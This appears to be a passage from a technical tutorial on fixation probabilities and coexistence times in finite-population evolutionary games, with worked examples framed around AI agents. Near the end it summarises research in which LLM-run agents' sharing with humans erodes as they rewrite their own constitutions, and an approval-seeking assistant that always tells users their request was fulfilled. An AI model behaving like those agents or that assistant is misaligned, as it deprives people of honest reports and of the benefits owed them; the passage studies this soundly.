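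The coexistence time is also very sensitive to the measured bias. If the largest bias were 0.20 instead of 0.25, it would be less than half as long, and at 0.30 it would more than double. In the dominance case, the same error would only move the lone mutant's chance of taking over between 0.18 and 0.26. Traulsen and Hauert add that coexistence times are averages over a very broad distribution, so a single run may be much shorter or longer than the mean.

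A small test population may not show coexistence. Antal and Scheuring examine games with b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, in which the two types coexist if a is below 3. When a is close to 3, takeovers in small populations are faster than under pure drift, and the exponential slowdown appears only in larger populations. An experimenter who sees one behaviour win quickly among a dozen agents therefore can't assume the same would happen among a thousand.

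When selection favours the majority behaviour, the products rise to 486 at the halfway point before falling, and their sum is about 17,000. A lone mutant therefore takes over about 6 times in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 under pure drift. Nearly all mutants disappear within a few generations. Those that do take over need about 80 generations, less than half the neutral time, because they must get quickly through the region where selection opposes them or they die out, and selection helps them once they pass the halfway point.

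Antal and Scheuring's large-population results show the same contrast in speed. The number of generations a successful takeover needs grows as ln N when one type dominates or when selection favours the majority, as N under drift, and exponentially in N under coexistence. If the payoffs tie at one end only, so that a = c or b = d, it grows as the square root of N. Antal and Scheuring also evaluated the exact sum for about 50,000 random games at each population size from 2 to 100. Takeovers were never slower than neutral in majority-favoured games, and never faster than neutral in games where a lone A and a lone B each had a better than neutral chance of taking over. Both patterns remain conjectures for finite populations, because they were tested numerically but not proved.

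### What weak selection changes

When Nw is well below 1, the exact sums reduce to small corrections to the drift results. The rule that selection favours a coordination mutant if x* is below one third follows from the sum for φ(1). The payoff difference at n enters every product q(k) with k at least n, and there are N − n of these, so differences at low n count more. With those weights, the average share of mutants is one third, so a linear payoff difference averages to zero exactly when it crosses zero at x* = 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert explain intuitively that an invading mutant on its way to fixation meets its own type a third of the time on average.

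If x* lies between one third and two thirds, a lone mutant of either type has a worse than neutral chance, so both behaviours resist replacement. In coexistence games the inequality reverses, and weak selection favours the mutant's takeover if x* is above one third. (Traulsen and Hauert's text puts that threshold at two thirds, but their formula gives one third.)

A different threshold determines which of two competing conventions lasts longer when mutants of both types are rare and appear equally often. For large N, a lone A is more likely to replace a population of B's than a lone B is to replace a population of A's if x* is below one half. Under the Fermi rule, this holds at any selection intensity. With a = 1.1, b = c = 0, d = 1, a population of 100 and w = 0.25, a lone A takes over about 3.4 times as often as a lone B, although both almost always fail.

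Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how slight selection alters the two times. They write the mutants' payoff advantage as un + v, where v is roughly the advantage of a rare mutant and u is the change with each additional one. Under the Fermi rule, the times in updates are approximately

until either type has taken over: 2NH + vN(N − 1 − H)w

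when the mutant wins: 2N(N − 1) − uN(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)w/18,

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). The mean fixation time depends only on v, because most mutants vanish while they are still rare. The conditional time depends only on u. A behaviour that is always better, but whose advantage shrinks as it spreads, therefore takes longer to sweep the population than a neutral one would. This happens only under weak selection, and strong selection makes the same sweep faster than neutral.

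Altrock and Traulsen checked the exact times against ten million simulated runs and found that the linear corrections work only for w up to about 1/N. Above that, they can give impossible values. For the majority-favoured population in the table, where Nw is 25, the weak-selection formulas give a lone mutant a takeover chance of −3 per cent and a takeover time of −82 generations.

### When the sums are enough

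When there are two behaviours and one agent changes at a time, a computer can evaluate the exact sums. For 100 agents, a short loop computes them from 99 values of T⁺ and 99 of T⁻. The calculation doesn't need WKB, and at N = 100 the exact coexistence time is more accurate than the leading WKB estimate.

WKB is still useful because it shows how the answer scales with population size without a new calculation for each size. In the coexistence example, doubling the population multiplies the time by several hundred. WKB also extends to cases without exact sums. Assaf and Mobilia list games with more than two types and updates that change n by several at once among these cases. A population choosing among three assistants is an example of the first, and a shared log that converts five agents in one update is an example of the second.

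Spontaneous switching calls for a different sum, since neither end is absorbing any more. The mean number of updates before n mutants first become n + 1 is

e(n) = 1/T⁺(n) + γ(n) × e(n − 1),

starting from e(0) = 1/T⁺(0), where T⁺(0) is the rate at which a mutant first appears. Adding e(0) to e(89) gives the mean time until 90 of a hundred agents first show the behaviour. It does not say how long they will keep it.

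The computation can also fail without warning. In their study of payoff scaling, Han and colleagues calculated which of four strategies would prevail in a simulated population of 100 under the Fermi rule. They multiplied the payoffs by up to 1,000, which is equivalent to multiplying the selection intensity. At the two largest scales, 100 and 1,000, the products of γ exceeded the range of double-precision arithmetic, and every fixation probability rounded to exactly 0 or 1. More than one strategy then appeared impossible to displace, so the long-run mixture had no unique solution and the solver returned an arbitrary one.

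Han and colleagues therefore used 200-digit arithmetic for their main results and kept the double-precision solver as a check. The two solvers agreed to about one part in a trillion at a payoff scale of 10, but at a scale of 100 their probabilities differed by 1, the largest difference possible.

Large populations cause the same problem even when selection is mild. In the majority-favoured example, the largest product is about e^(N/16), which passes the double-precision limit of roughly 10^308 at around 11,000 agents. Storing the logarithm of each q(k) and subtracting the largest logarithm before exponentiating and summing avoids this. It is also safer to compute 1 − φ(n) directly as φ(1) × [q(n) + … + q(N − 1)], because subtracting φ(n) from 1 loses most of the digits when φ(n) is very close to 1.

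## How long coexistence lasts before one behaviour takes over

When each behaviour does better in the minority, selection keeps pushing the population back towards a mixture, which ends only when random fluctuations bring n to 0 or N. The WKB approximation gives a formula for how the mean time until this happens depends on N, selection and the payoffs. Assaf and Mobilia derived it by extending a method that Assaf and Meerson (2009) developed for populations that die out, in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations*.

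### A distribution that slowly leaks

Let P(n) be the probability that the population has n mutants after t updates. This probability changes as populations move between neighbouring values of n:

dP(n)/dt = arrivals − departures.

Arrivals are P(n − 1) × T⁺(n − 1) from below plus P(n + 1) × T⁻(n + 1) from above, and departures are P(n) × [T⁺(n) + T⁻(n)]. Physicists call this the master equation.

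Suppose we start ten thousand populations of a hundred agents, each with 50 mutants. Within a few dozen generations they spread out around 50. After that the histogram of n keeps its shape, while a population occasionally reaches 0 or 100 and drops out. So for n between 1 and N − 1,

P(n) ≈ ρ(n) × exp(−t/τ).

The fixed shape ρ(n) is the quasi-stationary distribution, meaning the distribution of n among populations that have not yet fixated. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes* (2026) traces the study of such distributions back to Yaglom's work on family lines that are bound to die out. The constant τ is the escape time. In each update, a fraction 1/τ of the remaining populations fixates.

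A population can drop out only from n = 1, by losing its last A, or from n = N − 1, by losing its last B. Hence

1/τ = T⁻(1)ρ(1) + T⁺(N − 1)ρ(N − 1).

The two terms are the probability fluxes into the two ends, and A's chance of winning is the second term divided by the sum. We therefore only need to find ρ(1) and ρ(N − 1), the probabilities that a surviving population is one agent away from each end. In the example below, ρ(1) is a few in ten thousand for a hundred agents and about 6 in a trillion for four hundred, so estimating it by counting visits in a simulation quickly becomes impractical as the population grows.

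### Solving for the shape

Substituting ρ(n) exp(−t/τ) into the master equation leaves −ρ(n)/τ on the left-hand side. Since τ is very large, this term is negligible, and

0 = T⁺(n − 1)ρ(n − 1) + T⁻(n + 1)ρ(n + 1) − [T⁺(n) + T⁻(n)]ρ(n).

The WKB step is to look for a solution of the form

ρ = constant × exp[−N S(x) − S₁(x)], with x = n/N.

S is the action, and S₁ is a smaller correction. Removing one mutant lowers x by 1/N, which lowers N S(x) by about S′(x), the slope of S. So ρ(n − 1) is about ρ(n) × exp(S′), and ρ(n + 1) is about ρ(n) × exp(−S′). Neighbouring probabilities may differ by a large factor, and the method keeps that factor whole. Putting both into the equation and dividing by ρ(n) gives, to leading order,

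T⁺(x)[exp(S′) − 1] + T⁻(x)[exp(−S′) − 1] = 0.

This has the form of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of classical mechanics, with S′ in the role of momentum. It has two solutions. One is S′ = 0, which corresponds to the ordinary motion towards the mixture that the replicator equation describes. The other is exp(S′) = T⁻/T⁺, which describes the most likely route away from the mixture and against selection. Integrating it gives

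S(x) = −∫ ln[T⁺(x)/T⁻(x)] dx.

S has its minimum at the mixture x*, where T⁺ equals T⁻, and rises towards both ends. The barrier to a takeover by A is S(1) − S(x*), and the barrier to a takeover by B is S(0) − S(x*). The same quantity appeared in the exact sums, because the logarithm of the product q(k) is approximately N[S(k/N) − S(0)] for large N.

The next order in 1/N gives S₁ = ½ ln(T⁺T⁻). Near x*, ρ is close to a normal curve with standard deviation √[N/S″(x*)], where S″ is the curvature of S, and making that curve sum to 1 fixes the constant:

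ρ(n) = T⁺(x*) × √{S″(x*)/[2πN T⁺(x)T⁻(x)]} × exp{−N[S(x) − S(x*)]}.

### Why the ends need their own solution

This expression fails close to n = 0 and n = N. Both rates go to zero there, so the square-root factor diverges, and treating n as continuous is not valid when n is only 1, 2 or 3.

Near n = 0 there is a simpler route. While mutants are rare, T⁺ and T⁻ are both proportional to n, and their ratio T⁺/T⁻ is nearly a constant, R. The equation for ρ then has the exact solution

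ρ(n) = ρ(1) × (Rⁿ − 1)/[(R − 1)n].

For values of n well above 1 but well below √N, this solution and the WKB expression both hold. Equating them there gives ρ(1):

ρ(1) = √[N S″(x*)/2π] × T⁺(x*) × (R − 1)/√(t⁺t⁻) × exp{−N[S(0) − S(x*)]},

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the slopes of T⁺(x) and T⁻(x) at x = 0. The same steps near n = N give ρ(N − 1).

Using the WKB expression at n = 1 without this matching would make ρ(1) too large by a factor of about R/(R − 1). Populations that reach n = 0 never come back, so fewer of them are found at n = 1 than the expression for the middle implies. In the example below, the factor is 4.5, so the predicted escape time would be 4.5 times too short.

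The diffusion approximation cannot, in general, be used to estimate how long coexistence lasts. *Extinction Rates for Fluctuation-Induced Metastabilities* explains that in one model of extinction, the solution near zero holds only for small numbers and the diffusion solution holds only near the population's usual size. These ranges don't overlap, so the WKB approximation is needed to connect the two solutions.

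The diffusion approximation also changes the barrier, because it replaces ln(T⁺/T⁻) in the integral with 2(T⁺ − T⁻)/(T⁺ + T⁻). The two expressions are nearly equal when selection is mild. *Extinction times for birth-death processes* finds that the resulting extinction times agree well with exact ones only near the threshold at which a population can just sustain itself. In a coexistence game with a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, under the Moran rule at w = 1, the lower barrier is 0.306 by WKB and 0.289 by diffusion. For 200 agents, that small difference makes the diffusion estimate of the escape time about 30 times too short.

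### The formula under the Fermi rule

Under the Fermi rule, ln(T⁺/T⁻) is simply w times the payoff difference between mutants and residents. It falls in a straight line from w(b − d) at x = 0, through zero at x*, to −w(c − a) at x = 1. Each barrier is therefore the area of a triangle. For a takeover by A, the base is the distance from x* to 1, which is (c − a)/(c − a + b − d), and the height is w(c − a). Half the base times the height, multiplied by N, gives the exponent

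wN(c − a)²/[2(c − a + b − d)] for a takeover by A,

wN(b − d)²/[2(c − a + b − d)] for a takeover by B.

When nearly every agent is a mutant, a mutant's payoff is c − a lower than a non-mutant's. A must overcome this disadvantage to finish taking over, so (c − a)² appears in A's exponent.

To get a time rather than an exponent we also need the factors in front. Write g for c − a and h for b − d. Combining Assaf and Mobilia's results for ρ with the rates at the ends, and counting time in generations, the rate of takeovers by A is

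r_A = √(wN/2π) × gh/(g + h)^(3/2) × sinh(wg/2) × exp{−wNg²/[2(g + h)]}.

The rate for B, r_B, has sinh(wh/2) and h² in place of sinh(wg/2) and g². Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and sinh(x) is close to x when x is small. The escape time is τ = 1/(r_A + r_B) generations. Assaf and Mobilia count τ in single updates, so their times are N times larger and contain a factor of √N where the formula in generations has 1/√N.

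### A worked example

The earlier payoffs a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, now under the Fermi rule with w = 0.5, give g = h = 0.5, x* = 0.5 and a height of 0.0625 for each barrier. In a population of 100 agents, the number of mutants varies around 50 with a standard deviation of about 14.

| N | N × barrier | Escape time by WKB (generations) | Escape time by the exact sums (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
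| 50 | 3.1 | 182 | 246 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2,930 | 3,590 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 1.07 million | 1.17 million |
| 400 | 25 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

If every agent reconsiders its behaviour once an hour, the exact times are about ten days for 50 agents, five months for 100, 134 years for 200 and 24 million years for 400. A mixture that looks temporary in a small trial can therefore be effectively permanent in a population eight times larger, because something other than random copying, such as a new release, would end it first.

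The WKB estimate is 26 per cent too low at N = 50, 18 per cent at 100, 9 per cent at 200 and 4 per cent at 400. This is good accuracy for a quantity that grows a billionfold over the table, and it improves at the large values of N where direct simulation stops being possible.

The copying bias here is the same as in the coexistence population of the earlier table, whose exact escape time was 3,800 generations. The difference arises because Assaf and Mobilia simplify by letting an agent meet itself when they average payoffs, which in the earlier example would weaken the bias by about 1 per cent. That change shortens the escape time by about 6 per cent at N = 100, because N multiplies the barrier in the exponent. Larger errors in w distort the estimate more as the population grows. Overstating w by a tenth lengthens the WKB estimate by about 60 per cent for 100 agents and more than tenfold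 for 400.

The choice of copying rule matters at least as much. With the same payoffs and the same w, the Moran rule gives an escape time of about 12,800 generations at N = 100 and 68 million at N = 200, by the same method. The Fermi rule depends on the difference between two fitnesses, and the Moran rule on their ratio. Near x = 0 the fitnesses are 0.85 and 0.60, so the difference is 0.25 but the logarithm of the ratio is 0.35. Assaf and Mobilia point out that the exponents for the two rules have the same leading term when w is small, but at w = 0.5 and N = 200 the choice of rule changes the escape time about sixtyfold. A forecaster who knows the payoff advantage of one behaviour but not how agents respond to it cannot give a useful estimate of the escape time for a population of this size.

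### How the theory compared with numerical solutions

Assaf and Mobilia tested their formulas against numerical solutions of the master equation, mostly under the Moran rule and with payoffs at or near those of the example. At N = 150 and w = 0.4, the predicted ρ(n) matched the numerical one far into the tails, but a normal curve with the same centre and width did not. The predicted escape times agreed with the numerical ones as w varied, at N = 100 and N = 200. The predicted ratio of A's chance of winning to B's also agreed with the numerical ratio at N = 100 and N = 300. Mobilia and Assaf had earlier reported similar agreement at w = 0.5.

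They call the agreement excellent, which is true for the exponent. But their graphs show the logarithm of the time, where an 18 per cent error is hard to see. For the Fermi rule they plotted the ratio of the two chances, not the time itself, so the column of exact values in the table above tests the Fermi formula more directly.

### The mutants must first establish themselves

All these times start from a population that has already reached the mixture. In this example, about four in five lone mutants are lost before that happens. Averaging these quick losses with the very long coexistence times would describe neither outcome, so a forecast should report the chance of establishment and the escape time separately.

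Assaf and Mobilia tested how many initial mutants are needed for the formula to hold. In a population of 300 under the Moran rule, they computed A's chance of taking over from 5, 10, 20 and 30 initial mutants and compared it with the prediction, which does not depend on the starting number. The computed values approached the prediction as w increased, and did so at smaller w when there were more initial mutants. When selection is weak, even 30 mutants may disappear before the mixture forms, so the starting number has to be close to Nx* for the formula to hold.

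### Which behaviour wins, and how long the wait is when it does

In the symmetric example, A and B are equally likely to win. If c rises from 0.6 to 0.7, residents gain a little more from meeting mutants. The mixture shifts only from 50 to 45 per cent mutants, but A's chance of winning falls to about 9 per cent for a hundred agents and about 1 in 18,000 for four hundred. The ratio of the two chances contains the factor exp[−wN(g − h)/2], so any lasting asymmetry between the ends almost entirely decides the outcome once N is large enough.

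In such a population, the mutants' chance of winning is the same over a wide range of starting numbers n. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) asks when such a plateau indicates a stable mixture in the infinite population, and reports unexpected behaviour in hawk–dove (anti-coordination) games when x* is not one half. The formula suggests that this happens because the height of the plateau goes to 0 or 1 as N grows, and the fixation probability then looks as it would if one behaviour always did better. A behaviour that almost never wins in the end may still share the population for a very long time, so the escape time is needed as well as the chance of winning.

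Assaf and Mobilia compute the conditional mean fixation time for A as 1/r_A, the inverse of the flux into n = N. It is easy to misread this as the average over the runs that A wins. With c = 0.7 and a hundred agents, the inverse flux is about 32,000 generations for A and 3,200 for B, while τ is about 2,900.

The two outcomes are like two alarm clocks that ring at random, A's at rate r_A and B's at rate r_B, where the first to ring ends the game. The mean wait for A's clock would be 1/r_A if nothing stopped it. But A wins only if its clock rings before B's, and the mean wait in those runs is still τ, or 2,900 generations.

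In *Probabilistic Non-asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Algorithms*, a study of programs that share memory and eventually deadlock, Champagnat, Schott and Villemonais (2018) prove a general result: if a process starts from its quasi-stationary distribution, the time until it stops is exponentially distributed and independent of where it stops. Antal and Scheuring's proof that a lone A and a lone B take equally long to win also supports this, since it could not hold if the two waits were 32,000 and 3,200 generations. The inverse fluxes are still useful for finding which behaviour wins, because A's chance of winning is τ × r_A.

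Because coexistence times are exponentially distributed, about one mixture in ten ends within the first tenth of τ, and about one in twenty lasts longer than 3τ. A mixture that has survived for 10,000 generations has the same expected time remaining as it did at the start, provided the rates have not changed.

### When the formula applies

The derivation assumed that τ is exponentially large, so it requires

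N × [S(0) − S(x*)] and N × [S(1) − S(x*)] to be much larger than 1.

The WKB formula requires N times the barrier to be well above 1. For the Fermi rule, Assaf and Mobilia summarise this as w being much larger than 1/N, but the payoffs also matter. In the symmetric example, N times the barrier is Nw/8, so Nw has to be well above 8. With N = 100 and w = 0.01, N times the barrier is only 0.125. The formula then gives about 2,300 generations, while the exact time from an even split is about 140, hardly more than under pure drift. When N times the barrier is this small, the exact sums or Altrock and Traulsen's weak-selection approach should replace WKB.

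Both barriers need checking, because a mixture made up mostly of one behaviour can have a very low barrier to losing the other. Suppose c − a = 0.9 and b − d = 0.1, so mutants make up a tenth of the mixture. With N = 100 and w = 0.5, Nw is 50, but N times the barrier to losing the mutants is only 0.25. Ten mutants among a hundred agents are few enough for chance to remove them, so the mixture is not long-lived and the theory does not apply.

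### Tipping points and third behaviours

The formula for S(x) also works with rates measured directly from agents, and selection may then change direction more than once. Suppose mutants do badly while very rare, do well above some tipping point, and then settle into a mixture at a higher share. If the population drifts from the mixture down to the tipping point, selection will usually remove the remaining mutants. The integral for the barrier to losing them should therefore run only from the mixture to the tipping point. In their review, Assaf and Meerson show that the factor in front of the exponential also changes for this kind of escape, and no longer depends on N when time is counted in generations.

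Adding a third behaviour can make the first loss happen sooner and still leave two behaviours that coexist for a long time. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) considers strategies that lie on either side of a game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Two strategies on opposite sides form a metastable mixture, which lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size. If both are on the same side, one takes over in a time proportional to population size. With three strategies, two must share a side, and one of those two is always the first to disappear. This happens comparatively quickly, and the remaining two strategies then coexist for an exponentially long time.

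## The chance that a few mutants win when the majority is favoured

When each behaviour does better in the majority, selection pushes the population away from the tipping point x*, so a mixture does not last. The action S has a maximum at x* in these games, whereas in a coexistence game it has a minimum there. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) analyses the extreme case where selection completely overrides chance. A population that starts at the tipping point then becomes uniform after N/2 updates on average, or half a generation, while a coexisting population under the same conditions never does.

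A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the small probability that a few mutants spread from near n = 0 past x*.

### Comparing neighbouring starting numbers

Assaf and Mobilia begin with the amount by which one more mutant raises the chance of a takeover,

δ(n) = φ(n + 1) − φ(n).

Since φ rises from 0 to 1, these amounts are all positive and sum to 1, so they behave like a probability distribution. As in the exact sums, each is T⁻/T⁺ times the one before.

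The amounts therefore increase until the tipping point x* and decrease after it, so the distribution has a single peak at x*. φ is an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0 for small n and rises steeply around x*.

The WKB step is the same as for coexistence times. Writing δ as exp(−N times a function) and solving order by order gives −S for the function and a correction of √(T⁻/T⁺). Making the bell curve around x* sum to 1 fixes the constant:

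δ(n) = √[|S″(x*)|/(2πN)] × √[T⁻(x)/T⁺(x)] × exp{−N[S(x*) − S(x)]}.

This expression needs no separate solution near the ends. Both rates vanish there, but only their ratio appears, and the ratio stays finite.

A lone mutant's chance is δ(0). Under the Fermi rule it is

φ(1) ≈ √[w(a − c + d − b)/(2πN)] × exp[w(d − b)/2] × exp(−N × barrier),

with barrier = w(d − b)²/[2(a − c + d − b)].

The barrier is again the area of a triangle. Its height is w(d − b), the disadvantage of a mutant among residents, and its base is the distance from 0 to x*.

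For n mutants we add up δ(0) to δ(n − 1). If selection is mild enough for neighbouring terms to be similar, the sum becomes an area under the bell curve:

φ(n) ≈ ½{erf(z) − erf[z(1 − n/n*)]}, with z = √(N × barrier) and n* = Nx*.

Here erf is the error function, which measures such areas. If selection is so strong that each term is much larger than the one before, the last few terms make up most of the sum. Assaf and Mobilia then use δ(n)/[T⁻/T⁺ − 1] instead. They compared the full sum with numerical solutions for 100 individuals under the Moran rule, at w = 0.2 and w = 0.7, and could not tell the two curves apart at any starting number.

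### A worked example

Suppose all the agents in a group write files in one format, and one agent starts using another. Let a = 0.6, b = 0.2, c = 0.1, d = 0.7 and w = 0.5, under the Fermi rule. The tipping point is one half and the barrier is 0.0625, the same height as in the coexistence example. For the last column of the table, we assume that each agent spontaneously tries the new format once in 10,000 generations.

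| N | N × barrier | Chance that one mutant takes over (WKB) | The same by the exact sums | Mean wait for a takeover (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 102,000 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 million |
| 200 | 12.5 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 610 million |

The WKB values are 2 to 4 per cent too high. At N = 100 and 200, nearly all of this error comes from including an agent's interaction with itself in its average payoff, so a forecaster can get even more accurate values by keeping the exact payoffs.

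The chance of takeover rises steeply with the initial number of mutants. For ten mutants among a hundred, the exact sums and the error-function formula both give a chance of 0.21 per cent. That is 35 times the chance for a single mutant, and 3.5 times the combined chance for ten mutants that appear one at a time, each after the previous one has failed. The chance is about 1.7 per cent for twenty mutants, 8 per cent for thirty and 24 per cent for forty.

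The copying rule matters here, as it did for coexistence. With the same payoffs and the same w, a lone mutant's chance of taking over at N = 100 is about ten times smaller under the Moran rule.

### From a chance to a waiting time

If mutants keep appearing, one of them eventually succeeds. The mean wait is

1/(new mutants per generation × chance that one takes over).

With 100 agents, a mutant appears every 100 generations and about one in 17,000 succeeds, so the wait for a successful mutant is the 1.7 million generations shown in the table. If each agent reconsiders its format once an hour, that is about 190 years, compared with 12 years for 50 agents and 70,000 years for 200. If the mutant format were neither better nor worse than the majority's, the wait would be about 10,000 generations in all three populations, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a proportionally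 smaller chance of success.

Antal and Scheuring's results imply that a successful takeover is quick, taking about 80 generations for 100 agents, or a little over three days at one generation an hour. Someone watching this group would see single agents try the new format every few days and give it up. This would go on for decades or centuries, and then everyone would change within a week. The failures don't help predict when a takeover will come, because each new mutant faces the same odds as the last.

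The conversion assumes that a failed mutant's behaviour has died out before the next mutant arrives. Failures last about four generations in this example, so the assumption is safe at one mutant per 100 generations. It does not hold if each agent tries the new format every few hundred generations, because several mutants are then present at once. They support one another, so the true wait is shorter than the formula gives. The sum for spontaneous switching, which builds up the time from n mutants to n + 1, covers that case.

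### Where the diffusion approximation fails

Many published fixation probabilities come from the diffusion approximation, which changes the exponent here as it does for coexistence times. A common linearised version also replaces the diffusion expression, 2(T⁺ − T⁻)/(T⁺ + T⁻), with its tangent at the tipping point x*. The tangent is accurate near x*, but a few mutants start far from there.

Assaf and Mobilia calculate the resulting errors for the Moran rule. The error in the exponent grows as Nw² for the linearised version and as Nw³ for the full one, so the linearised version becomes exponentially wrong once w reaches about 1/√N, and the full version once w reaches about 1/N^(1/3). For 100 agents these limits are about 0.1 and 0.2. For 10,000 they are about 0.01 and 0.05, so even a selection intensity that looks weak can be too strong for either version to be accurate.

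Mobilia and Assaf tested the linearised version on 100 individuals with a = 4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 3.8. At w = 0.1 it agreed well with the numerical solution, with an error of about 7 per cent for the smallest numbers of mutants. At w = 0.75 the errors were exponentially large. A calculation from the formulas puts its estimate for a lone mutant in that case nearly 300 times too high. The WKB curve matched the numerical one at both intensities. In further tests with ten initial mutants, the diffusion results became less accurate as either w or N increased.

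The Fermi rule is an exception. Its ln(T⁺/T⁻) is a straight line in x, so it coincides with its tangent and the linearised version works very well. Assaf and Mobilia call this a coincidence without general implications. An analyst who checks the diffusion approximation on the Fermi rule and then applies it to rates measured from real agents could be badly misled, because the log ratio of those rates may not be linear in x.

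### Why weak selection gives a different verdict

By the one-third rule, weak selection helps a lone mutant take over when the tipping point is below one third. At finite selection strength w, the factor exp(−N × barrier) eventually outweighs this help as N grows. Assaf and Mobilia conclude from this that selection always opposes a few mutants.

In the same game, a lone mutant's chance of taking over can be above or below neutral, depending on the selection strength w. With a = 0.8, b = 0.6, c = 0 and d = 0.8, the tipping point is one fifth. Among 1,000 agents with w = 0.0001, Altrock and Traulsen's weak-selection formula gives a lone mutant a chance 0.7 per cent higher than the neutral 1/1,000. At w = 0.5, the exact sums under the Fermi rule give about 4 in 10 million, about 2,400 times lower than neutral.

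The word "always" needs some care, though. Among 100 agents at the same w = 0.5, the mutant's chance is 1.2 per cent, still above the neutral 1 per cent. N times the barrier is only 1 there, even though Nw is 50, which would suggest finite selection. The product to check is therefore N times the barrier, as with coexistence times. In a trial with 100 agents, the new behaviour could take over slightly more often than a neutral one would, even in a game where it would practically never take over among 1,000.

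### Rare mistakes in economics

Economists studied a similar question about which of two stable conventions a society ends up with if people occasionally make mistakes. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, credits Foster and Young (1990) with the idea of stochastic stability, which Kandori, Mailath and Rob and, separately, Young developed in 1993. They hold the population size fixed, let every agent err with a small probability ε, and calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not fall to zero as ε shrinks towards zero.

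In the simplest version, agents always choose the best reply to what the others are doing, except when they err. About x*N agents have to err together to leave the all-B convention, and about (1 − x*)N to leave all-A. The convention that takes more mistakes to leave wins in the long run, so A wins if x* is below one half. Economists then call A risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to do either. In the stag hunt, for example, everyone does best if they all hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer, and the safer convention can win.

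The condition x* < ½ also decides which of two lone mutants is more likely to take over under the Fermi rule, and here too the wait grows exponentially with population size, but the exponents are very different. In the economists' model, the wait is of the order of (1/ε) to the power x*N, because mistakes alone have to carry the population over the tipping point. In the file-format example, with 100 agents each erring once in 10,000 rounds, the chance that fifty err in the same round is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. When agents copy imperfectly, a single mutant is enough, because chance copying can then carry the population over the tipping point. The wait therefore grows only as 1/ε as ε falls. Ellison, also writing in 1993, pointed out how long the waits in the economists' model become in large populations.

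The order in which we take the limits of rare mistakes and large populations can also change the answer. In *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, where agents meet random partners, the efficient convention wins when mistakes become vanishingly rare in a population of fixed size, while the risk-dominant one wins when the mistake rate is fixed at a low level and the population grows. A small enough population can reverse the first result. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* gives a condition under which leaving the efficient convention takes one mistake and leaving the risk-dominant one takes two. A real group of agents has a particular N and mistake rate, so it is safer to compute with those values than to rely on either limit.

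Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, brings stochastic stability to AI agents. In the model, agents run farms that grow barley or hops, and they need a partner with the other crop to brew beer. Each agent gives some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion, which wins it more farms. Enforcers give humans a share s and refuse to trade with selfish agents, who give nothing. Each type does better in the majority, but enforcers carry the extra cost of sharing. Under a Moran process, Chassang finds exact chances for a lone mutant of either type:

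selfish among enforcers: (2 − s)^−(N−1)

enforcer among selfish: [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

When mutations of both kinds are rare and equally frequent, each type's long-run share of time is the chance that its mutants take over, divided by the sum of that chance for both types. The enforcers' share is therefore at most (1 − s)^(N−1), which is about 10⁻³⁰ with s = 0.5 and 100 agents.

Chassang also simulated 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, each with a written constitution that the model revised after every round. In populations that began with strict enforcers, who also required their partners to be selective, sharing with humans had fallen to an average of about 6 per cent by the last twenty of the 100 rounds, much as it had for agents that shared but did not enforce. Chassang suggests that stochastic instability helps explain the collapse. It predicts the direction but cannot explain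 the speed. In a population of 100 with s = 0.5, a lone selfish mutant succeeds about 4 times in 10¹⁸, so at one new mutant per round, a takeover would take some 10¹⁷ rounds. The more likely cause is mutation pressure from constant rewriting, which can erode sharing without a lone mutant having to spread by luck. Every farm had a 25 per cent chance in each round of having a principle replaced, and, as Chassang notes, there are many more ways to weaken a commitment to humans than to rediscover it.

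The analysis suggested a better design, Chassang's pragmatic enforcers, which share and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority and otherwise behave like selfish agents. In the model, this removes their disadvantage at low numbers, so a single pragmatic enforcer has at least the neutral chance of taking over. In the simulations, agents following a looser version of the rule delivered 4,334 units of beer to humans over the run, compared with 3,472 for strict enforcers (ten runs each, p-value about 5 per cent), but sharing still declined over time.

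### A barrier to adopting an audited assistant

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) applies the waiting-time formula to people choosing between two AI assistants. One seeks approval and always tells users that their request has been fulfilled. The other audits each request for harm, and may ask questions, propose a change or refuse. Users compare experiences and switch by the Fermi rule. While few people use the auditing assistant, it seems slow and evasive, and the approval-seeking assistant's failures look like isolated bad luck. As more people switch to the auditing assistant, the other's shortcomings become common knowledge. The auditing assistant's perceived advantage therefore rises from negative to positive as its share of users grows, which makes adoption a coordination game with a curved payoff difference.

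The barrier is the area between that curve and zero, from no adoption up to the tipping point, multiplied by the strength of selection. Lewis-Sandy divides the time between spontaneous trials of the audited assistant by the chance that one trial spreads to everyone, which for a large community gives a mean wait proportional to

√N × exp(N × barrier)/(trials per unit of time).

Adoption has to finish before the community runs out of some limited resource, such as computing budget or patience. This sets a maximum community size, which grows only with the logarithm of the resource. With a barrier of 0.0625, doubling the resource would make room for about 11 more people. There is also a minimum size, 1/(½ − x*), where x* is the tipping point. Above that size, in the model, the audited assistant is always more likely to replace its rival than to be replaced by it. If the tipping point is 40 per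 cent, the minimum is ten people.

Here N is the number of people whose experiences are independent. A large community that keeps repeating the same few stories therefore has a small N, which makes a lucky takeover easier in this model. The deadline is also a less sharp cutoff than the formula suggests, because Lewis-Sandy compares it with the mean wait. Waits of this kind are roughly exponentially distributed, so a community whose mean wait equals the deadline still has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

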